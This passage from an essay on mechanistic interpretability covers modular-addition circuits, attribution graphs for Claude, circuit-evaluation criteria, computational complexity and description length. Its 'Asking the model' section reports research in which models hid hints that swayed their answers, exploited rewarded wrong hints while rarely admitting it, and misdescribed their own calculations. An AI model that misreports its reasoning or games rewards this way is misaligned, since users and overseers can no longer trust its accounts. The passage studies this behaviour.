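In one small network, researchers went beyond finding the important parts and worked out the algorithm. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 = 37. The model has four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums.

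The model uses a few whole numbers k, each of which sets a frequency w = 2πk/113. For each frequency, the calculation goes like this:

1. The token vectors turn the inputs a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Each number is now an angle on a circle.
2. The attention heads and the MLP layer add the two angles, using the identities
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
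3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
   The values of cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this step is only a weighted sum.
4. The model adds up the results for all its frequencies, and the highest total wins.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the maximum at every frequency. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. The model mainly uses the frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows what each contributes to a right answer and two wrong ones, with all frequencies weighted equally.

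| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Off by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Off by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At k = 14, an error of 8 is almost exactly one full turn (8 × 14 = 112), so that frequency barely helps distinguish the wrong answer from the right one. The network relies on the other frequencies to distinguish them.

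Nanda and colleagues checked each stage. The weights from the MLP neurons to the output scores consist almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the sines and cosines of w(a+b) explain 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activations. The final formula explains 95% of the variance in the output scores. When they replaced the model's scores with the formula's, the loss on the test sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so the part they couldn't explain was making the model's predictions slightly worse.

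The ablations are the best evidence, since a good fit alone could be a coincidence. Removing the five key frequencies reduced the model's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. A sixth frequency is prominent in the token vectors, but later parts of the model barely use it.

The algorithm also cleared up a puzzle about training. The network soon got every training sum right, but it did badly on new sums until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to look for, they could measure the algorithm's growth separately from the memorised answers. They found that it had developed gradually while the network was still doing badly on new sums. The sudden rise came later, when a training penalty on large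 weights removed what the network had memorised.

This is close to a complete explanation, but the conditions were very favourable because researchers could run every possible input and already knew the mathematics. The result may not apply to other networks that do the same task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found networks that learned a different algorithm for modular addition, which they called "pizza", and networks that ran several algorithms in parallel.

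### Building a more readable copy of a large model

Researchers have no formula to look for when a language model completes a sentence about Texas. The features in a sparse dictionary are easier to read than raw activations, but Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda pointed out in 2024 that such a feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, which makes it unmanageable to follow one feature through an MLP layer to the next. To avoid this problem, they explored transcoders. A transcoder learns to produce an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, whereas an autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives. The transcoder does this with a much wider layer in which few features are active at once.

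Anthropic developed this into a method for tracing large models, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Their cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at each layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones:

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l · x_l)
ŷ_l = sum over layers j ≤ l of D_jl · a_j

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l lists the feature activations at that layer, and E_l and D_jl are learned tables of weights. JumpReLU is a version of ReLU that outputs zero until its input passes a threshold. Training brings ŷ_l close to the real MLP output and penalises feature activity. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, and an average of about 235 were active per token.

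Replacing the original model's MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model. In an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in about 50% of cases, on a demanding test that left out tokens the original predicted with more than 80% confidence. That isn't accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues repair the replacement for each prompt. If an MLP output was 10 and the transcoder gives 8, an error term adds the missing 2. They also fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. These repairs force the replacement to give exactly the original output, so the match is no evidence that the two models work the same way.

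They then draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

With attention fixed, the strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to "say Austin", it adds 1 to that feature's input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Pruning removes about nine in ten nodes but loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group the remaining nodes by hand.

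### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have worked out the state first, or learned to associate the two cities directly.

The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues labelled "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then together activate "say Austin". In the shorter one, arrows run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

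These findings describe the replacement model, so the researchers tested them on the original. When they inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" activity with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

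The last test is the most convincing, because the model used the new state correctly. Inhibition is weaker evidence, because Lindsey and colleagues set features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which, as with the entity cells, does more than remove their contribution. Their technique also guarantees that some effects inside the network agree with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

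The graphs also show some planning. Given a first line ending in "grab it", the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

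Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. One path in its graph estimates the sum as roughly 92. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path goes through "lookup table" features, such as one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs them. A feature's total input is a sum of one contribution from each number, so

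input(1, 4) + input(2, 3) = input(1, 3) + input(2, 4)

Suppose one feature could detect "the sum is 5" directly, by adding a contribution from each number. Its input would be positive for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total as those two, because they are made of the same four contributions. At least one of them would also be positive, so the feature would wrongly respond to a sum of 4 or 6. The network therefore can't get from the two numbers to their sum in one step.

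Interventions mostly supported the two-path account. Inhibiting the features for the final 6 left the size estimate intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. But inhibiting the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same reasoning, so the account is not exact.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got its answer. It described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. The graph for the answer in that conversation contained the same features as before and showed no such procedure. They propose that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's account of its own calculation can therefore be fluent and arithmetically correct, yet describe a different calculation from the one it performed.

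The lookup features also work outside arithmetic problems. The one for "6 plus 9" is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This suggests they had found a part of the model that does addition in general. But Ameisen and colleagues admit they mislabelled many of the arithmetic features at first, when they had only text examples to go by. They could correct the labels by testing all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but there is no complete list of inputs to test for features that concern, say, refusing a request.

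### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues found that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

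Some of the missing computation is in the error terms. They have arrows going out but none coming in, so a path traced back to one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

Another risk is that the replacement model uses different steps from the original. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both models and compared the effects. The effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The cross-layer design can also hide steps. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's partner, a transcoder trained layer by layer shows a path of seven consecutive "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merges into the first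 layer. Merging them makes the graph easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model builds up the concept over several layers.

Fixing the attention weights leaves out a whole class of steps. For a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B. It doesn't show how the model knew that B was right. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of this gap. If a head's query and key are each a sum of features, its attention score is a sum over pairs:

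(q1 + q2) · (k1 + k2) = q1·k1 + q1·k2 + q2·k1 + q2·k2

In the multiple-choice example, the important pairs involved "correct answer" features on the text of option B. Moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. But with 200 active features at each position, one head would already have 40,000 pairs. The softmax function also makes the attention given to one position depend on the scores of the others, so a full explanation must include why the head didn't attend elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the cases where not attending to a position matters. They also found that when researchers disable some heads, others compensate, which can make an important head look unnecessary.

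### Tracing through the neurons themselves

A replacement model would be unnecessary if the original neurons were good enough. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as dictionary features, and traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. For a given input, they approximate the network with a linear one, use it to trace each neuron's effect on the answer, and then test the resulting circuit on the original network.

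A circuit of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on the task of choosing between singular and plural verbs. Two technical choices made this possible. The first was to use the neurons' own activations. Earlier studies had used the MLP layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together, and the change made circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was a better attribution method, which closed the remaining gap between neurons and dictionaries.

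Two hundred neurons is far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands per token that inneratom-ai found were needed to preserve a model's predictions, but the two tests measure different things. Arora and colleagues measure only the difference between two verb forms, so anything that raises "is" and "are" equally cancels out, including whatever leads the model to predict a verb. They also replace the other neurons' activations with their averages, which keeps whatever all the sentences have in common. Their result shows that one narrow choice can depend on few neurons. The connections are less sparse, and about 100,000 of them were needed to get above 80% faithfulness.

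They also repeated the Dallas example on the version of Llama trained for chat. The method selected 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups as in Claude, including "Texas" and "say a capital", and changing the activity of five of the groups changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. Finding the same steps in another company's model, without a transcoder, makes it much less likely that they are an artifact of the method. But they chose the 23 neurons knowing what Lindsey and colleagues had found, and the circuit also includes the other 234.

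Using neurons removes the error terms, since there is no copy to be inaccurate. It doesn't help with attention, which Arora and colleagues also hold fixed. They concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Long answers and agents

Each of these traces explains one token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports difficulty with prompts longer than about a hundred tokens and with long chains of internal reasoning, because tracing loses information at every step. It can also take a researcher more than an hour to understand one graph. At that rate, understanding a 1,000-token answer would take over 1,000 hours, and somebody would still have to work out which tokens mattered and how the graphs fit together.

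Even input attribution is difficult when outputs are long. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that existing methods need a number of operations proportional to M × N to attribute M output tokens in a context of N tokens. For an answer of 2,000 tokens in a context of 10,000, M × N is 20 million. The scores also tend to credit the model's own reasoning instead of the original input. If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas" before it answers "Austin", most of the credit may go to the written word "Texas" and little to "Dallas" in the question. Pan and colleagues' method treats a whole span of text as one target, which makes it much faster, and is meant to pass the credit back to the original input. It still only scores each input and doesn't show the steps of the computation.

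Agents add another difficulty because they act on their surroundings and then read the result. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a failure of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model from 2024, on live websites in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* At each step, the model received a list of the actions that the page allowed and had to choose one. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it invented one that wasn't on the list. For instance, when it was asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't among the options.

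A linear probe could often predict that the model would invent an action before it had written anything. The probe scored a random invented action above a random valid one 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along a probe's direction corrected 85% of the invented actions but spoiled 7% of the valid ones. If those rates held for all 2,071 actions, this would correct about 574 and spoil about 98. But a small change in how the prompt listed the actions removed much of the effect, so the direction partly reflected formatting. Finding the direction also doesn't explain why the model invents actions.

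The search for a circuit was less successful. The best intervention on attention heads and MLP layers fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions, which suggests that no small set of components is responsible. Patching showed that the list of actions influences the choice, but did not show which property of the list causes the errors. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same value before, so it could recover the value from its own history when the researchers corrupted the list.

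Patching also requires two runs that differ in only one respect, like "The parents" and "The parent". Aghzal and colleagues tried to make such pairs by deleting the valid action that the agent had chosen, but the agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases. After a single step, the two runs also had different pages and histories, so their activations could no longer be sensibly matched.

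## How can one tell whether an explanation is correct?

A circuit can reproduce a network's answers and still explain poorly how the network gets them. Kevin Wang and colleagues therefore proposed that a circuit should be faithful, complete and minimal. Niels and Iván restate and criticise these criteria in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*. Arora and colleagues tested completeness by removing a whole circuit at once, but Wang's criterion also requires the circuit to match the network when researchers remove only some of the circuit's parts. A minimal circuit contains no irrelevant parts.

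To make these measurable, let F be a score on the task, M the whole network, C the circuit, and C∖K the circuit without the parts in K.

- Faithfulness: |F(C) − F(M)| is small.
- Completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of parts taken from C.
- Minimality: for every part v of C, there is some K for which removing v as well changes the score a lot.

Suppose a task has two halves, each worth 0.5. Part A does one half. Part B1 does the other, and a backup, B2, takes over only if B1 fails.

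| Part removed | Score of the circuit {A, B1} | Score of the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The circuit is faithful and minimal, but the last row shows that it isn't complete. Anyone who relied on it to disable the behaviour would remove B1 and find the behaviour unchanged. The compensating attention heads that Kamath and colleagues found are backups of this kind.

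A circuit can also pass all three tests while containing useless parts. Suppose part A does the whole task alone, while two other parts always output +1 and −1, which cancel out. Removing either one ruins the answer, so each looks necessary, but removing both changes nothing. The minimality test misses this because it checks one part at a time. Niels and Iván argue that it should cover every group of parts, though even a circuit with 50 parts has about 10¹⁵ groups to check.

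### Trying the method on a random network

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that explains it as well as it explains a trained network must be relying on something other than what the trained network learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues applied this check to saliency maps and found that some barely changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. Such a map may outline a zebra convincingly, but the outline comes from the photograph and the method, not from anything the network learned about zebras.

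*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the check to sparse autoencoders, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and copies with random parameters. A language model described 100 dictionary entries from each autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the entry.

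In the larger models, descriptions of entries from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained models. When Heap and colleagues fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each token's vector, the scores fell nearly to chance. This shows that the random networks passed a test that it was possible to fail.

The likely reason is that a random network still receives the same vector whenever the word "zebra" appears. If its layers preserve enough of that vector, an autoencoder can find an entry for "zebra", and the description "the word zebra" will be accurate without being evidence that the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they counted how many distinct tokens activate an entry. In trained models, entries in later layers respond to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts,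 while in random copies they still respond to only one token or a few.

The result doesn't hold for every model. The random copies of the smallest models scored noticeably worse than the trained ones, and an earlier study of chess-playing transformers found that autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained networks than from random ones. The result also doesn't undermine explanations supported by changing the model's answer. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California", the model named California's capital, which a random network can't do.

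### Rephrasing the input

If a sentence keeps its meaning when someone rewords it, a good explanation of how a model reads it should mostly survive too. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, published in September, tested this on sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five open models. They compared the 20 most active features before and after the change using the Jaccard index:

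J = features in both lists / features in either list

If the two lists of 20 share s features, J = s/(40 − s). Ten shared features give 10/30, or 0.33.

The table shows the average over a model's layers. In the first column of results, one word before the word under study is replaced with a synonym. In the next column, all the content words before it are replaced with synonyms, and in the last, a language model rewrites the sentence.

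| Model | Replacement | One synonym | All synonyms | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
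| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.79 means the lists share 17 or 18 features, and 0.13 means they share four or five. Neither kind of replacement is consistently more stable.

These figures are worse than the paraphrases themselves would give. Ladner and Althoff recorded the activations for a sentence's paraphrases, drew the smallest box around them, and searched the box for the point with the least overlap. If two paraphrases give (0, 0) and (1, 1), the box also contains (1, 0), which may not match any sentence. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so nearly all of the box lies away from the recorded points. Ladner and Althoff also chose words with many senses. In their main example, four of the top eight features for the request "Describe how someone could culture a sample" are biological.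 All four disappear at a point in the box built from swaps such as "somebody" for "someone", but the search that found this point aimed to suppress them.

A search can only show that the error is at least as large as the worst one found. To prove an upper limit, Ladner and Althoff used a verifier, a program that calculates with whole ranges of numbers. If x lies between 1 and 2, for example, then 3x − 1 must lie between 2 and 5. The verifier proves an upper limit on the error δ, the largest difference in any coordinate between the replacement's output and what it should reproduce, anywhere in the box. For the autoencoder on an early layer of GPT-2, they proved that δ stays below 1. In later layers, both the proven limit and the errors found by search were much larger.

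Retraining the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 to keep the whole range of possible errors small lowered the proven maximum error by about 90%. It also cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which made the result easier to read. But the guarantee is still weak. In one run the median proven maximum was about 50, while the typical box extended only 0.69 from its centre in its widest direction. The true error may be much smaller. For very small boxes, retraining instead raised the median maximum from 11 to 30. Of the 20 leading features, the retrained autoencoders could provably keep only two or three.

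These results are hard to interpret mainly because the model's next-token prediction also changed for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases. If the model processes the new sentence differently, a faithful explanation should change too. Ladner and Althoff accept this and attribute part of the low overlap to the model. Repeating the measurement on real paraphrases that don't change the prediction would give a fairer estimate, although a model can also reach the same word by different steps.

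Stability alone doesn't show that an explanation is correct. A replacement that activated the same 20 features for every input would get a perfect stability score of 1 without explaining anything.

### More than one explanation can fit

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation can meet the usual criteria. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes an exhaustive search of small networks trained on logical functions. The search turned up several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of the same circuit, and several algorithms that agreed with interventions on the same network. For example, on inputs of 0 and 1, the output of the second neuron in exclusive-or network A matches both "the count minus one, if positive" and "both inputs are on".

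A second paper by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), treats circuits as estimates from noisy data. The measured effect of a part varies a lot from input to input. Fast approximations add further error, and small changes to the data or settings can produce a very different circuit. Without a measure of this variation, readers can't judge how reliable a published circuit is.

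Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the choice of settings affects explanations of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. In this task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as how to ablate parts of the model and how to score the circuit, then used fixed code to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers matter most and how widely the computation is spread. Slightly under half of the combinations produced a statement, and two statements picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour is located in the early layers, and the second most common was that it is located in the late layers.

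Much of that disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and looked only at the layers named in the statement, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1%. The rate for random circuits was 38.2% on the same measure, so the real circuits do carry some information, but less than one would hope.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a more reassuring interpretation: circuits with different parts may carry out the same computation. If so, researchers could agree about the algorithm even if they disagree about the wiring. Mahale tested this and found that pairs of circuits behaved alike barely more often than chance, with an agreement score of 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But a third of the circuits had only 10 connections out of a possible 32,491. Some of them may simply have been bad explanations, in which case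 their disagreement would be weak evidence about whether good explanations agree. The experiment also covered only one small model and one task.

### Why the best circuit is hard to find

Agreeing to look for the smallest faithful circuit wouldn't guarantee a unique answer, because several circuits can tie for smallest. Even finding one is hard in general, as Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved for multilayer perceptrons in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They studied the problem of deciding, given a network, one input and a number u, whether a circuit of at most u neurons produces the same output as the whole network.

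The proof turns a problem known to be hard, telling whether a group of people includes k who all know one another (a clique), into the problem of finding the smallest circuit. It uses a network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, an input and an output. A pair's neuron is active only if both people's neurons are in the circuit, and the output is active only if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are. For k = 3, a working circuit needs three pair neurons. Eight neurons in total (the input, the output, three pairs and three people) are enough only if the three pairs link the same three people. So anyone who could always find the smallest circuit quickly could also find cliques quickly.

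Finding cliques is NP-complete, and so is this circuit problem. This means a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It also means that a polynomial-time method for finding answers to either problem would give one for every other problem whose answers can be checked in polynomial time. Most researchers assume that no such method exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

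Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is even harder. A computer can check a circuit on one input by running it. But if each input consists of 30 yes-or-no values, there are about a billion possible inputs, and a great many of them must be checked unless the network has some helpful structure. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version of the problem belongs to a class believed to lie beyond NP. They think the difference in difficulty between checking one input and checking all of them partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail elsewhere.

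The clique network has four layers however many people there are, so the computing time can explode even when the number of layers stays small, as it does in practice. More generally, Adolfi and colleagues show that limiting depth, circuit size and several other quantities doesn't help, assuming a second conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1]. Roughly, it states that for problems like clique, no method can confine the explosive growth in computing time to a factor that depends only on k, the group size. Checking every group of 10 among 1,000 people, for example, means checking about 2.6 × 10²³ groups.

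In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying a logical formula, needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose cost grows more slowly than any such exponential. For OpenAI's algorithm, Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the cost as

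2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

This isn't polynomial, so P ≠ NP could still be true, and the NP-completeness results still hold. The second conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], has lost some support. It followed from the hypothesis's implication that no method for finding cliques could do much better than trying the groups. But the refutation doesn't show that the conjecture is false.

The new algorithm is also unlikely to find circuits in practice. With logarithms to base 2 and a hidden constant of 1, the exponent for a million variables is still about 967,000. The results of Adolfi and colleagues rule out a polynomial-time method if P ≠ NP, but one can no longer cite the Exponential Time Hypothesis to argue that the search must take exponential time.

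These results concern the worst possible network, and training might produce easier ones. Adolfi and colleagues consider that possible but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They also identify easier questions. One can quickly find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another, which is essentially how Yona and colleagues found their entity cells. One can also quickly find a faithful circuit together with one neuron it can't do without, by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes. The last neuron removed is the one needed by the circuit that was left just before its removal. The rest of that circuit may contain any number of superfluous neurons. Existing tools that prune a network part by part are well suited to this easier problem, which would explain why they often find useful circuits but seldom the smallest.

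### Asking the model

A language model's own explanation of its answer may be wrong, although asking for one would be much simpler. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match its attribution graph.

One can test a model's stated reasons without looking inside it, by supplying a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in about 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. In a second experiment, a model learned during training to exploit hints that led to wrong but rewarded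 answers. It did so on almost every question, but in most of the training setups its reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

The rates for these two 2025 models differ enough that neither should be assumed to hold for newer models. A model that leaves out a hint also hasn't necessarily said anything false, since it might weigh the hint together with real reasons and report only the reasons. But a user who reads the reasoning to check for improper influences needs to know about the hint. Written reasoning is better evidence when the model can't do the task without it, because the model then has to do some of the computation in the written steps. It needs little or no written reasoning to answer a multiple-choice question when the answer is hinted at.

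### How much is enough

Researchers disagree about what an explanation has to achieve. Barez and colleagues distinguish an ambitious approach, which aims for a complete account of a network's mechanisms, from a pragmatic one, which judges methods by whether they help with a practical safety task.

The right standard depends largely on whether the claim is that something is present or absent. To show that Claude uses "Texas" on the way to "Austin", a few good interventions are enough, even if we know little about the rest of the network. To show that a bank's model never uses an applicant's ethnicity, someone has to rule out every route by which it could, including backups that act only when the main route fails. As Ladner and Althoff point out, a replacement model can also be faithful and still have no feature for the dangerous thing, so nobody will see it there. The pragmatic standard is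 reasonable for debugging, where people soon discover that an explanation is wrong because the fix doesn't work, but it gives much weaker support for a claim that a model is safe.

An explanation used in an audit must also be one that different people would reach. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the system's general logic. Mahale proposes that a circuit-based statement is fit for this purpose only if at least 80% of defensible analyses lead to it, or 90% or 95% under stricter versions. In the GPT-2 experiment, 41% of analyses led to the most common statement. The 80% threshold is a sensible minimum for an official document, but people can agree on a wrong explanation, and a regulator could produce agreement by prescribing one set of settings.

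Every standard also depends on which inputs people test. In network A, the first neuron alone gives the right answer for three of the four inputs, so a tester who never tried 1 and 1 would call that neuron a faithful circuit. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that explanations of language models can likewise appear faithful on the data used to find them but not on other data. If an explanation holds for each of 1,000 randomly chosen passages, it probably fails on fewer than 0.3% of passages of that kind. This doesn't limit the failure rate on jailbreaks or the other unusual texts on which testingthewaters wants researchers to test explanations.

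Some researchers are trying to prove that an explanation holds beyond the examples they tested. *Certified Circuits* looks for circuits that stay the same when the set of examples changes within stated limits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that a circuit remains faithful under small changes to the input, so far for vision models. Ladner and Althoff hope to cover a whole language model by proving that the range of outputs from each block fits inside the range already verified for the next. For layer 6 of GPT-2, the verified range is still about five times too small. Even if they succeed, the guarantee would cover rewordings of sentences that someone had thought to include, but not a new kind of jailbreak.

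## Does a short explanation of a network exist?

An explanation that is too long to read doesn't help people understand a network, even if it has been proven correct. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic interpretability is based on the belief that networks have a mechanistic description people can understand, but researchers in the field don't yet share a formal definition of such a description. Information theory can at least define "short" precisely, by counting the bits in an explanation.

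### Counting the bits

The table of addition modulo 113 has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. Each entry is one of 113 numbers, which takes log2(113), or about 6.82 bits, so the whole table takes about 87,000 bits. The expression (a+b)%113, where % gives the remainder after division, produces every entry and takes 72 bits, at 8 bits for each of its nine characters.

A rule can be worth sending even if it has exceptions. The description length of some data is

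L = L(model) + L(data given model)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and the second is the number needed to correct its errors and fill in what it leaves open. If 100 entries of the table break the rule, the sender can list them, using 13.64 bits for each position and 6.82 for each correct value. The total is 72 + 100 × 20.46 = 2,118 bits, still far below 87,000. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model with the smallest total. The total is large for a crude rule because it needs many corrections, and for a rule that memorises the data because the rule is as long as the data.

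If someone had instead filled the table with random numbers, the sender would almost certainly have to send all 87,000 bits. Many tables contain both predictable and random entries. In the biographies that Allen-Zhu and Li invented, the city of work required no extra bits because it followed from the employer, but the birth date required its full 16 bits.

Description length depends on which models the sender considers. Kolmogorov complexity removes that restriction by using the length of the shortest program of any kind that outputs the data. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Any two-part description can be turned into a program that outputs the data, so its length is an upper limit on the Kolmogorov complexity, apart from a similar fixed amount.

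Most strings can't be shortened much, because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by more than 10 bits. There is also no procedure that can compute the length of the shortest program for every string, which is called the string's Kolmogorov complexity. A researcher can therefore show that a network has a short description by writing one down, but failing to find one does little to prove that none exists.

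### The argument from a complicated world

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that anyone will find a short description of a network that does what people do. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. But after training, its knowledge lies in millions of weights, and nobody can explain with similar brevity how it tells a cat from a dog.

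There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet a player who follows three rules, in order of priority, never loses. Nobody has found such a list for Go. People have written instructional books about the game for a long time, but any short list of rules still leaves out a lot of useful information.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that networks that handle the everyday world should be even harder to compress, because most of their information comes from a world full of peculiarities. Their example is balloons. Nobody could work out from general principles that balloons are made of rubber or foil, often belong to children or clowns, and are red in a famous song. They also point to attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Those networks do not readily shrink below about 100,000 free parameters, and the smaller versions are no easier to understand.

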